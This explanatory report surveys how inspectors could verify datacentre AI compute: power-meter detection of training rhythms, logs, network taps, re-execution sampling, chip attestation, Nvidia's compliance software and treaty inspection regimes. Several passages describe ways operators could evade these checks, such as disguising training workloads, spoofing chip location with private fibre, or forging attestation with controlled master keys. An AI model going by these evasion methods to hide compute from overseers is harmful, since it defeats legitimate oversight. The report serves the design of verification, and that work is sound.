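Putting a probe on every chip would be a large project, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies what a single meter on the building's supply might reveal. In a typical large training run, all the chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power, so the site's electricity use rises and falls about once a second. Inference doesn't produce this regular pattern, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

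The rhythm can vary, since one overheated chip or slow cable can delay the whole run. The team therefore used an algorithm, developed by other researchers for sonar, that follows a slowly changing frequency. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second, so the 15-minute readings that a utility might keep for billing would not be enough.

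Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step defeated the algorithm. In its strongest form, this disguise hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute observations. Over a full day, the algorithm still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At that rate, an inspectorate monitoring 25 honest sites every day for a year would get about nine false alarms, few enough to investigate individually.

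These figures come from simulated power data, and a real site could be less favourable. Data-centre and grid operators already have good reasons to smooth rapid power swings. A large enough battery could remove the rhythm completely, and Kimpson and colleagues did not model one. They also left out training that doesn't proceed in synchronised steps.

None of the four studies used a TPU or a Trainium chip, and none classified network traffic. Training on TPUs also alternates between calculation and communication, so it probably produces a similar rhythm. Someone would have to measure how strong that rhythm is and how it differs between chip generations before an audit could rely on it.

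### Shared halls, other work and imitation

In Kimpson and colleagues' main simulation, one training run used 90% of the site's AI power. A cloud hall may serve many customers at once. A run on 5,000 of a site's 100,000 chips would use about 5% of the power, and the team did not test shares below 20%. The inspector could put meters on smaller groups of racks, but would then need more meters.

Electrical measurements also cannot identify a customer. For that, the inspector needs rental contracts, bills and evidence of who controls each account. A developer might split one training run among several cloud providers to keep each part below a reporting threshold. Rahman and Tajdari note that detecting this depends on every provider being able to recognise training on its own machines. Google or Amazon could help an inspector investigate a tenant, since the tenant does not control the hardware,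 but they could not play the same role in an audit of their own projects.

GPUs also run non-AI work such as scientific simulations, and a program that repeats a heavy calculation every second could produce power readings that look like AI training. This should happen less often with TPUs and Trainium chips, which are more specialised. Baker and colleagues suggest moving such work to ordinary processors, or letting the inspector read the code if it is not sensitive. Where neither is possible, someone would have to develop a separate test for that kind of program.

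An operator could also try to make hidden work imitate declared work. Baker and colleagues worry that an operator might compress a declared workload into fewer chip-hours without changing its signature, freeing the remaining hours for other work. They recommend finding out whether this is possible before relying on signatures.

The disguises researchers have tested make training less efficient. Gargiulo and Kulp's four disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. Kimpson and colleagues' most effective one did not slow the chips, but in small experiments the model needed 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same quality. A company might find these losses unattractive, but a state with plenty of chips might accept them.

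### What the operator's logs can show

Of these sources, only logs could cover all four kinds of rule. Large data centres use scheduling software to assign jobs to chips, and it normally records when each job started and ended, which chips it used, and which account requested it. Training jobs also save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters, at intervals during the run. An inspector could use these records to see what ran, for how long and for whom.

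The operator writes the logs and could falsify them. The inspector can detect later changes by collecting a hash of each day's log that evening. The hash does not help if an entry was false from the beginning, so the inspector also has to compare the logs with other evidence. A job that supposedly occupied 10,000 chips overnight should appear in the power readings. If a cloud customer paid for it, the customer should have a bill for the same hours. But when Google trains its own model on its own TPUs, no outside customer has a bill to compare.

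### Copying network traffic

A network tap is a device that copies the data passing through a cable. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use similar equipment to record their traffic. In an AI data centre, taps could capture users' prompts, models' answers, and the files that enter or leave a group of chips.

The amount of data depends on where the inspector puts the taps. For inference, Cankaya would draw a boundary around each group of a few hundred accelerators and tap only the cables that cross it, which avoids the heaviest traffic because that stays within the group. Training requires either a much larger boundary or taps on the fast links between accelerators, which carry so much data that the inspector would probably have to sample it. Engineers are still testing whether a device that splits off some of the light in a fibre works reliably at that speed.

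In-house networks are harder to tap. Google connects its TPUs with links of its own design, and one group of seventh-generation TPUs can have up to 9,216 chips, far more than the few hundred Cankaya considers. Dividing such a group into smaller ones would cut across its fastest connections. To interpret the captured data, an inspector would also need Google's documentation of how the chips exchange data, and would have to test whether it was correct.

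Another approach is to limit how much data can leave a group of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but very slow ones to everything else. Sending text answers takes little bandwidth, but training across several groups requires the chips to exchange updates to the whole model. For a model with 400 billion parameters, one uncompressed update at two bytes per parameter is 800 gigabytes, which would take more than nine days to send at one megabyte a second. The inspector would not need to see any code, and Scher and Thiergart think small changes to existing technology would be enough.

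Reinforcement learning may weaken this limit. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a developer could generate attempts at tasks on 95% of its chips, all under inspection, and calculate the model updates on the remaining 5% in a secret data centre. The developer would still have to keep sending new versions of the model to the inspected chips, and the limit would slow that down.

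### Running samples again

Logs and traffic show what the operator claims to have computed. The inspector tests the claim by re-execution, running a random piece of the declared work again on a separate cluster that both sides trust. If the same model and input produce a different output, the claim may be false.

Sampling works very well for inference, because each answer is a small, separate piece of work. If a share p of the operator's claims about its answers is false, a sample of n claims has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of including at least one false claim. An inspector who checks the claims for 3,000 answers and finds no errors can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the claims are false, whether the operator produced a million answers or a billion.

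However, two machines can give slightly different outputs for the same work even when the operator is honest, because chips round numbers after each calculation and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. To reproduce an output exactly, the inspector needs to know the chip model, the model's parameters, how the operator divided the work among chips, the software version and the number of requests processed together. Cankaya has reproduced the arithmetic of a small language model, Qwen3 4B, with software that imitates the original hardware's order of calculation. He describes the software as a proof of concept that he has not optimised for speed.

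His work used Nvidia's mathematical libraries. For a TPU, Google's compiler turns the model into instructions and helps determine the order of the calculations. The inspector would need Google to disclose enough about the compiler to imitate it, or would have to rerun the calculations on TPUs, which the audited company designed. Cankaya has a partial solution to the problem of relying on untrusted chips. The inspector gives them only the inputs, so a chip designed to cheat would not have the false output it needed to match. A separate, much simpler computer holds the claimed output and makes the comparison.

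*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a test that tolerates small differences. All traffic passes through a device that the inspector controls. The inspector then checks how well a permitted computation predicts randomly chosen outputs. The better the prediction, the less room the outputs have for the results of secret work.

Training is much harder to check this way because each step depends on the one before. The inspector has to start from a saved checkpoint, repeat the work up to the next one and compare the results. Suppose the 90-day run from the earlier example saved a checkpoint every hour and 1% of the hourly segments were false. Repeating one segment takes 100,000 chip-hours, or 100 hours on a trusted cluster with 1,000 chips of the same speed. For a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment, the inspector would have to repeat 274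 segments. More frequent checkpoints would shorten this work considerably but take up much more storage, since the table assumes 10 terabytes for each checkpoint.

| Time between checkpoints | Storage | Segments to repeat | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 22 petabytes | 274 | 3.1 years |
| 10 minutes | 130 petabytes | 294 | 204 days |
| 1 minute | 1,300 petabytes | 298 | 21 days |

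The operator might also design code or data specifically to pass these spot checks, and Baker and colleagues list detection of this as an unsolved problem. Re-execution also needs the trusted cluster, which does not yet exist. Harack and colleagues think that countries could verify the use of data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but one scheme they describe requires a jointly verified data centre and purpose-built verification hardware in the other data centres.

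### Cankaya's low-trust system

Cankaya combines taps and re-execution in a system for rival states that do not trust each other's chips. It has to work with existing accelerators, and he wants it to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%.

The taps calculate hashes of all traffic that enters or leaves a group of chips and send only the hashes to the inspector, while the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspector chooses some of the hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to an auditing room inside the data centre. The room has no outside network connection and contains at least three small computer clusters, including one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party. Each cluster repeats the sampled work, and the room releases a result in an agreed format only after the clusters' outputs are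 compared. The inspector might learn, for example, that an approved model produced an answer, but not what the answer was.

An operator could try to get data past the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya does not think anyone can block these routes completely, but he thinks it is realistic to limit them to less than a few thousand bits a second. Guards, cameras and inspections would have to protect the equipment continuously.

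The taps need protection from both sides. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a design in which each side's processors calculate the hashes separately and check the other side's results. Cankaya notes that such a design still needs engineering tests and a secure way to raise an alarm if the processors disagree. Nobody has yet built the dedicated circuit he wants for removing hidden messages from network traffic. He also asked for *If you can't trust then verify* to emphasise that the system is a proposal and that many parts need extensive work.

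Cankaya expects the system to deter cheating even if it checks only a small sample, because a state that wants to keep its violation secret fails if it is caught even once. Commenters on his post *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, objected that a single detection deters a cheater only if alarms reliably indicate cheating. If honest sites also triggered them, an operator could keep its violations rare enough to pass for false alarms, and inspectors might learn to ignore alarms.

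Suppose the system checks a million records a day and wrongly flags 0.01% of the honest ones. It would raise about 100 false alarms a day, normally varying by about 10, so nobody would notice five extra alarms from forbidden work on any one day. Over 30 days, the 150 extra alarms would stand out from a normal variation of about 55, but only if the inspector knew the false-alarm rate precisely. A 10% error in the estimate of that rate would throw off the expected monthly total by 300 alarms.

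Cankaya recognises this difficulty and proposes tests to find the common causes of false alarms. He also proposes an agreed series of increasingly detailed investigations to determine whether each alarm was caused by error or malice, but he has not specified the steps. The difficulty is most serious for rules on how people may use a model, because the system would rely on AI software to judge the content of prompts and answers. Checking whether a model is on an approved list should cause fewer false alarms, because that is a factual question.

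One reader also doubted that operators could make every part of a large training system reproducible. Cankaya replied that the main inference programs already give repeatable results under fixed conditions, and the reader accepted this for inference but not for training. Cankaya suggests beginning with inference and auditing finished models until methods for checking training are ready.

The system covers only chips the operator has declared, and Cankaya leaves the search for other data centres to other methods. The same reader warned that expensive monitoring would encourage operators to move important work to unmonitored chips, which would make an accurate count of the whole fleet even more important.

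## What chip-level attestation would add

With attestation, an inspector could receive signed messages from the chips every day instead of waiting for the next visit. These messages could identify each chip, help show where it is and report what it has computed. External methods can provide the same information, but with different precision, speed, intrusion and cost.

### Signed identity

Attestation uses two matching keys, each a very long number. The chip keeps a private key, which it uses to sign messages. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but the public key cannot produce one. During production, the chip's designer signs the public key with its own master key, creating a certificate that the public key belongs to a genuine chip.

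To check a chip, the inspector sends it a random number. The chip adds a hash of its firmware (its built-in software), signs both with a key it holds, and sends them back. The random number shows that the chip isn't reusing an old answer, and the hash shows which firmware it started with. The circuits that hold the key and compute the hash are called the root of trust, because every later check depends on them.

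An ECID identifies a chip as precisely as a private signing key does, but inspectors have to visit the data hall to read it and usually have to interrupt the rack's work. It is also easier to copy, because anyone who has read an ECID can repeat it, whereas a signature does not reveal the private key.

### Location from the speed of a reply

GPS is a poor way to locate a chip, because the signals may not reach a data hall and equipment costing about $200 can fake them. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends timing the chip's replies instead. The inspector sets up servers, called landmarks, in known places. Each landmark sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip through fibre takes 5 milliseconds or less, the reply must have come from within 500 km.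 Timing replies to several landmarks narrows the area where the chip could be.

An operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away. It can also make a chip seem closer if the inspector assumes the usual delays of the public internet and the operator has a faster private cable. For example, if a signal normally takes 15 milliseconds to reach a chip 1,000 km away and return, but takes only 10 on the private cable, the chip would seem to be 667 km away. IAPS considers this a threat from capable adversaries, and hyperscalers already have large private fibre networks.

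IAPS estimates that these methods are precise to roughly 10 to 1,000 km. This would usually be enough to tell whether a chip was in Ohio or China, but not whether it was in the declared hall or a warehouse across the road, whereas a visit can place it in a particular rack. An uncertainty of only 0.1 milliseconds in the chip's response time adds 10 km of uncertainty about its location.

Delay checks are cheap and easy to repeat. IAPS estimates that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, probably with no new hardware on the chip. If an inspector costs $200,000 a year including travel, $1 million would pay for one inspector for five years.

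### Signed reports of work

The chip would produce a signed workload report, which records facts about its work such as the number of operations and a hash of the program. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that such reports could also cover the training data and techniques. Encrypted links between chips could help show how many were working together. Some of these functions may need only new firmware if the chip already has features such as secure boot, which lets it start only with approved software.

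An auditor can't tell from a program's hash what the program does. Baker and colleagues describe checking a program's code as an open problem, because the operator may have deliberately made the code hard to understand. But they expect on-chip methods to leave smaller margins of error than any other approach if engineers can solve the remaining problems.

| Question | Method | Precision | Delay between checks | Intrusion | Cost or time to deploy |
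|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which chip is it? | Signed identity | One chip | A day or less | Software on every server | Low if the chip has a key; otherwise a new chip |
| | ECID read on site | One chip | Weeks or months | Inspectors in the hall, idle racks | Can start now, but needs staff |
| Where is it? | Reply times | 10 to 1,000 km | Minutes, if wanted | Signals to each chip | Under $1 million for several years |
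| | Visit, with cameras | One rack | Months, or none while cameras work | People and cameras in the hall | Visits can start now |
| What did it compute? | Signed workload report | Potentially every operation | Minutes, if wanted | May expose code or data | More research, often new chips |
| | Power meters and re-execution | An estimate, plus samples | Seconds for power, longer for re-execution | Meters, stored data, a trusted cluster | Fits existing chips, but needs more research |

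### Why external audit could be enough

Location checks were mainly meant for chips that pass between many owners. A hyperscaler's chips have one owner and mostly run at large sites that take years to build. Since five companies hold most of the world's AI computing power, an inspectorate could station inspectors near their main sites. TSMC makes almost all TPUs, so its packaging lists would cover nearly all of them.

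Under these conditions, inspectors' visits can be quite effective even if the chips have no special function. In the earlier example of a million chips at 25 sites, opening 11 racks at each site gave a 96% chance of finding 10,000 false chips grouped at one site.

External methods also work on chips already installed. A firmware update cannot add a protected key to a chip that has nowhere to store one. Baker and colleagues warn that an on-chip system might require replacing insecure chips. At $12,000 each, a million replacement TPUs would cost $12 billion.

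Attestation software could also create new security risks. Because it has to run on every server, a flaw might let an intruder into the whole fleet. Even ordinary readings can be sensitive, since Rahman and Tajdari showed that power, temperature and memory use can reveal training. If the same mechanism could disable chips, whoever controlled it could shut down a competitor's or another country's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. A meter that cannot send commands to the chip could not be used for a shutdown, though an intruder could still steal its data.

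### What external audit would miss

Visits leave long periods unchecked. To have a 90% chance of catching a 30-day absence, inspectors would need 27 surprise visits a year to the site. A daily request for signatures would reveal the absence by the next day.

Attestation is especially useful for finding small diversions. Suppose 1,000 chips are missing from a fleet of a million. Inspectors sampling whole racks would have to open about 2,670 racks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one false rack. With daily signatures, they would start with a list of the chips that had not produced one. If 0.45% of chips fail each year and each repair takes 30 days, about 370 signatures would be missing on a normal day. Another 1,000 would stand out, and the inspectors could ask to see all 1,370 chips.

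New chips cannot respond to attestation requests until someone installs them. An operator that receives 2 million chips a year and takes three months to install each one has 500,000 uninstalled chips at any time. It could claim that the missing 1,000 were among them, so inspectors would still have to visit warehouses.

External evidence is weakest on how the chips were used, because compute accounting is too imprecise to rule out a large hidden training run, even when the operator is honest. With a reliable count of operations from every chip, inspectors would not have to guess the operator's efficiency. Saved traces like those Shavit proposes would also let them catch a large training run by checking a small sample of chips.

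But attestation cannot reveal a chip that the operator never connected to the system. To notice that such a chip is missing, the inspector needs the factory's list of every chip it made. IAPS likewise recommends combining location checks with a central chip registry. Attestation would therefore replace many visits, but inspectors would still need the factory records.

### When the operator designs the chip

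An inspector can rely on a signature only if the operator could not have forged it. For in-house chips, the operator may control the master key, the firmware and the circuits that hold the private key. Google, for example, could use its master key to certify 10,000 TPUs that don't exist. It could also move 10,000 real TPUs to an undeclared hall and leave a small computer in the declared hall with copies of their private keys. The computer would answer every request correctly, with reply times consistent with the declared hall.

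A physical test could expose this trick. Inspectors would choose racks at random, disconnect them from the network and request a signature from each chip through their own cable. As with ECIDs, a random sample of about 300 chips would give a 95% chance of finding a false identity if 1% were false. The inspectors would also have to check that no other device in the rack was producing the signatures.

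False workload reports are harder to expose. The firmware could report an approved program while the chip ran another, or a hidden circuit could leave some operations out of the count. Inspectors would therefore have to vet the design before relying on the reports. This would involve several tasks:

- Reviewing the circuit design and the firmware's source code.
- Compiling the firmware independently and comparing its hash with the one the chips report.
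- Scanning randomly chosen chips to check that the factory built the design that the inspectors reviewed.
- Watching the chips create their private keys, and recording each public key with the chip's ECID at the packaging plant.

Matching a scanned chip to its design is one of the unsolved problems that Baker and colleagues list. Dies made with the same masks, the patterns a factory prints onto a wafer, should have the same circuits, so inspectors might need to scan only a few. But fuses and firmware can make identical circuits behave differently, so inspectors would have to check those too. Baker and colleagues also call for open-source security circuits that many outsiders have examined, and for chip designers to adopt them.

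The hyperscalers already have some experience with roots of trust. Google developed the Titan security chip for its servers, Amazon's Nitro system includes a security chip, and Microsoft designed one called Cerberus. Google and Microsoft also worked with AMD and Nvidia to start Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that designers can build into processors and accelerators. Caliptra makes the first of the tasks above easier because anyone can read its design.

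These systems mainly protect the operator and its customers against intruders, but an audit has to protect the inspector against the operator, who may have legitimate access to keys and firmware that an intruder would have to steal. A server's security chip also cannot attest to eight accelerators in the same machine unless it can reliably identify each one. Google's planned 8tx might provide more of the necessary functions, but a feature that keeps a cloud customer's data secret would still need outside vetting before an inspector could rely on it to audit Google.

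### Nvidia checks its customers

The trust problem is smaller when the company that designs a chip no longer owns it. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. According to Nvidia, the software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia had earlier presented the software as an optional service for monitoring the health of a fleet.

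A program on each server collects measurements from the chips, which sign them using certificates based on Nvidia's root of trust. Nvidia's service compares the measurements with those expected from genuine firmware and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. The customer controls the building but not Nvidia's master key, so it cannot certify a fake chip. For a TPU in Google's own data centre, Google could control both the building and the master key.

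Nvidia explains the identity check in detail but not how the software locates a chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* reports that the software can find a chip's approximate location. If it relied on internet addresses, a customer could fake the result much more easily than if it measured reply times. Nvidia has strongly opposed proposals in Congress to put tracking devices in its hardware.

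The system covers only a small part of Nvidia's chips so far. Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about 1.4% of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips in Huang's figures up to October 2025. Signed identity checks work on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation but not on Hopper, which is a serious gap for catching smugglers. In a June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren cited US allegations about exports and attempted exports of $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, both Hopper models. It was also unclear at the announcement when the requirement would start, which generations it would cover or what would happen to companies that refused, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026).

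Nvidia will also continue to inspect chips at customers' sites. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang testified that Megaspeed had blocked some inspections of shipments and that Nvidia had put it on a no-sale list, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. A supplier can at least stop selling to a customer that refuses inspection. Google's suppliers could in theory do the same, but they would lose one of their largest customers.

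Nvidia also has a financial interest in the sales it checks. Warren's letter quotes Huang's earlier claim that there was no evidence of any AI chips being diverted, but at the December hearing he said he believed smuggling was taking place (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). A government inspector would still need to be able to check the signatures independently and visit the sites.

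Google could play a similar role for the TPUs it sells. If Meta installed them in its own data centers, Google could check the signatures while Meta supplied the inventory and access to the racks. The two companies could still collude, but either one acting alone would find it harder to deceive the inspector than Google would about its own data centers.

### What the choice depends on

The choice between external audit and chip-level attestation depends more on the smallest diversion that matters than on the size of the fleet. External audit is suited to finding 10,000 missing chips if the factory lists are complete, but poorly suited to enforcing a limit such as 16 H100-equivalents per unregistered cluster. If one rack out of 15,625 were false, inspectors would have to open 95% of the racks for a 95% chance of finding it. Trustworthy daily signatures from the chips would identify the missing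 ones without inspectors having to open any racks.

The value of chip-level attestation also depends on the rule being enforced. Inspectors can enforce a cap on the number of chips by combining factory lists with site visits. If the rule instead limits how much training the chips may do, external methods leave much larger gaps, and signed workload reports would be worth considerable effort to develop.

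How far an inspector can rely on signatures depends on who might be cheating. A domestic regulator mainly worried about poor records could accept an operator's own attestation now and test it with occasional visits. A foreign inspector who suspects the operator and its government should treat those signatures as part of the operator's declaration until outsiders have vetted the chips and the keys.

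Even a sound new design would take years to cover the fleet. Suppose an operator has 6 million older chips without attestation and adds 2 million chips with it each year. If no old chips retire, a quarter of the fleet would have attestation after one year and half after three. An inspectorate would still need external methods for the rest, so it has good reason to build those methods first and add attestation as suitable chips arrive.

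## Who could inspect, with what legal powers and what protection for secrets

Without a legal right to see records and enter buildings, an inspector sees only what the operator chooses to show. In December 2025, for example, US senators Elizabeth Warren, Chris Van Hollen and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and three other data-centre companies, mainly to learn whether data centres were raising household electricity bills. All seven replied, but they left out much of what an audit would need.

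### What the companies kept back

*Big tech is increasingly promising to pay for spiking power costs* (Nilsen, 2026) reports that the senators asked each company how many data centres it had and how much power the sites needed. Google (2026) replied in a seven-page letter. It named the four continents where it has data centres and said electricity use grew by 27% in 2024, but did not give the number of sites or the power of any of them. Google clearly has the power figures, because it says in the same letter that it calculates the maximum electricity its data centres will need, from planning to operation, and shares detailed forecasts with utilities.

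Equinix, which rents out data-centre space, was more forthcoming. In a letter published with Google's, it said its shared US buildings had an average capacity of about 10 megawatts and that none exceeded 35. It withheld some details of sites and customers, citing confidentiality clauses in its contracts, and offered the senators aggregated figures and private briefings. Such averages are of little use to an inspector looking for hidden chips, because 10 megawatts can power thousands of seventh-generation TPUs.

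*Warren, Senators Secure New Commitments from Big Tech on Electricity Costs* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, reports that the companies did not answer questions about their contracts with utilities, including the rates they pay. Google said most terms of its supply agreements are confidential, with exceptions for disclosures required by law. A regulator with a legal order could therefore get documents that a voluntary auditor could not. Google may have to notify the utility before disclosing them, so an inspector who suspects the two are cooperating should approach both on the same day.

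The inquiry also raised doubts about whether public records name a site's real owner. Jacobs's *Senators probe whether AI data centers are driving up electricity costs* reports that the senators alleged companies used apparent shell companies to hide who owned data centres, and that landowners had to sign non-disclosure agreements with a buyer described only as a "Fortune 100 company". *Blumenthal Investigates Big Tech’s Use of Non-Disclosure Agreements*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, adds that such agreements reportedly stopped state and local officials from sharing the scale of proposed sites or even the owner's name. An inspector who searched planning records for "Google" or "Amazon" could miss these sites, and officials who knew the owner might not be free to name it.

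Some of this secrecy may be ending. According to UA.News' *US Senate questions benefits of AI data centers*, which summarises a TIME report, Microsoft told the investigators that it would stop requiring local authorities to sign non-disclosure agreements, and Amazon announced a similar policy, but Google and Meta did not agree to stop. Lawmakers in more than a dozen states have introduced bills against these agreements. Miller (2026) reported in *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* that only Delaware's had passed the legislature by August 2026.

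The senators sent letters, which companies may answer as they like, so the inquiry is evidence only of what companies volunteer and not of what they would do under a legal order. The senators also asked about electricity and jobs rather than chips. Companies would probably guard a list of chips at least as closely as a power contract.

### Four possible inspectors

The inspector could be a national regulator, a licensed private auditor, an international body or a team from a rival state, and each could demand different records.

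| Inspector | Records it could demand | Sites it could enter | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| National regulator | Those of operators, utilities, landlords and design partners in its country | Domestic sites, if a law allows it | No power over foreign factories; may want its own companies to succeed |
| Licensed private auditor | Those named in its contract, or in a law that requires the audit | Sites in any country where the operator agrees | The operator may choose and pay it |
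| International body | Those that member states have agreed to provide | Sites covered by the treaty | Depends on states for access, money and enforcement |
| Rival state's inspectors | Those that the treaty allows them to see | Sites covered by the treaty | The operator's secrets could reach a competitor or an army |

A national regulator is the easiest inspector to set up. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and that American meat plants cannot slaughter animals unless a government inspector is present. A data-centre law could similarly make inspection a condition of running a large site. Without such a condition, a US inspector might need a warrant each time a company refused entry. The Supreme Court ruled in Marshall v. Barlow's (1978) that workplace-safety inspectors generally need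 one in that situation.

States also have leverage through taxes. The senators' investigators found that sales tax exemptions on computer equipment can be worth more to developers than property tax cuts, especially as sites replace their hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Senate probe accuses Big Tech of misleading public on AI data centers*. A state could grant the exemption only to operators that report accelerators by model and serial number and let an inspector check them. An operator could refuse these terms and give up the exemption, but would then pay sales tax on every new generation of chips.

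A private auditor could inspect an operator abroad more easily than a regulator could, because its access comes from the operator's consent. But TSMC and the memory makers would have no duty to show the auditor their records. The law that requires the audit could make the operator get its suppliers' permission, and could count the audit as failed if any supplier record is missing.

A foreign team has the strongest reason to inspect thoroughly, and a national regulator may have the weakest. Under a treaty, domestic inspectors could do most of the counting, and a foreign team could recount a random sample. The foreign team would then see fewer secrets, but it would have to choose the sample itself.

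### What existing instruments reach

Most current AI rules concern models and safety practices. Under the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the European Commission can request documents from companies that provide general-purpose models, and it can evaluate the models. The strictest duties generally begin at 10²⁵ training operations. The documents include the number of operations used in training and the time it took, which an inspector could compare with a site's power records. But the Act does not require a list of the company's chips, and its articles on general-purpose models give the Commission no right to enter a data hall and count them.

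EU energy rules come closer to a physical audit. Since 2024, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power have had to report their power capacity and energy use each year. A hall with as few as about 300 seventh-generation TPUs would reach that threshold, at about 1.65 kilowatts per TPU including the equipment around it. Operators do not have to report how many accelerators they have. The Commission publishes only aggregated figures, so a European inspector would need legal access to the entries for individual sites.

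The United States came close to requiring companies to report their large computing clusters. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for them to report each cluster's location and computing power. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports on clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final.

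The proposed rule would have missed most of the fleets that concern Baker and colleagues. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the threshold equals about 101,000 H100s. A company could have kept several clusters of 50,000 without reporting any, if it did not connect them by a fast network. The rule also relied on companies' own reports, so a regulator would still have needed a way to check them.

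The Bureau of Industry and Security can already check chips abroad, but its end-use checks apply only to exports. They don't cover a TPU that goes from an American warehouse to a data center in Ohio. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, has the same gap because it would require location checks only on exported chips. The bill also depends on a mechanism in or around the chip.

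| Instrument | Smallest case it covers | Use in a chip audit | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | A model; strictest duties from 10²⁵ operations | Size and length of training runs | Number and location of chips |
| EU energy reporting | A site with 500 kW of IT power | Power and energy of each site | Number and type of chips |
| US cluster proposal (2024) | About 101,000 H100s in one cluster | Location and computing power | Smaller clusters; never took effect |
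| US end-use checks | Any controlled export | Presence of chips abroad | Chips that stay in the country |
| Chip Security Act (bill) | Exported advanced chips | Location of chips abroad | Chips that stay in the country |

Two California bills from 2025 deal with auditors rather than hardware. As introduced, SB 813 would let state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and AB 1405 would make people who audit AI systems enrol with the state. A legislature could set up a similar register for chip inspectors, but it would also have to give them the right to see asset registers and enter data halls. Companies can also promise to accept audits, as in the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, but such a promise gives inspectors no power to compel access.

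### A treaty with a chip register

The most detailed design for such powers is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would stop states from developing artificial superintelligence. It would create a Coalition Technical Body to run inspections under an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China.

The draft covers any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, if the chips are in one place or share fast connections. Seven seventh-generation TPUs exceed both limits, and nine Trainium3 chips exceed the memory limit. States would have to move all such groups into declared facilities, but the owners could keep the chips and use them remotely. Large data centres could stay where they are if inspectors could monitor them.

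| Duty in the draft treaty | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Submit the first register of chips | 120 days after the treaty takes effect |
| Update the register | At least every 90 days |
| Announce a planned transfer of chips | At least 14 days before; the technical body must approve it |
| Open a suspected site | 24 hours after the Council calls an inspection |
| Answer another state's concern | 36 hours to acknowledge it, 5 days to explain |

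The register would list the location, type and number of chips and how they are connected. It would include serial numbers or other identifiers only "where available". This exception is too broad for in-house chips, because an operator could say it had never recorded the numbers. The treaty could instead require operators to read each chip's ECID, at the latest when they next take its rack out of service.

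The 14-day notice would make secret movements harder to explain, but it does not suit repairs. If TPUs fail as often as the GPUs at the US supercomputing centre, a fleet of 4 million would need about 18,000 replacements a year, or roughly 50 a day. The draft allows emergency transfers for safety or security, which does not cover replacing failed chips. The technical body would need to approve routine repairs in advance and check the records afterwards.

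The draft provides for continuous verification at declared sites, using inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and repeated workloads. If the technical body decides that these methods cannot rule out forbidden work, the operator has to switch the chips off. This rule would give operators a strong incentive to cooperate, but it could also punish honest ones, since compute accounting left a fifth of the honest site's chip-hours unexplained in the earlier example. The draft also lets the body slow the connections between chips, rather than require a shutdown, to prevent large training runs.

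A state could request a challenge inspection of an undeclared site. While inspectors waited for access, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. A country would have to accept at most 20 such inspections a year. Twenty inspections would be enough to investigate a few suspicious campuses, but far too few to search for clusters of seven TPUs, which would fit in an ordinary office.

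The voting rule is a more serious weakness. Every challenge inspection needs consensus in the Council, so the United States could block an inspection in Ohio and China could block one in Guizhou. The inspected state also has to approve the individual inspectors. Scher and colleagues model the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote against it. Even with that stronger rule, no state has requested a challenge inspection. A veto would at least be visible to the other side, which could treat it as a sign of a violation.

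Scher and colleagues do not expect states to accept all this at once. They sketch a path that begins with limited declarations about chips. The United States and China would then exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of data centres. Later they would test ways of verifying chip use before the full treaty took effect. In a shorter alternative, states would declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days and those above 10,000 within the following 30 days. Starting with the largest sites matches what intelligence agencies can find first, although it gives an operator more time to split up a large site.

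Harack and colleagues study which agreements states could verify, and do not propose a single treaty text. They judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after about five years of serious effort. They would include both small and large data centres, and they assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty might have to cover.

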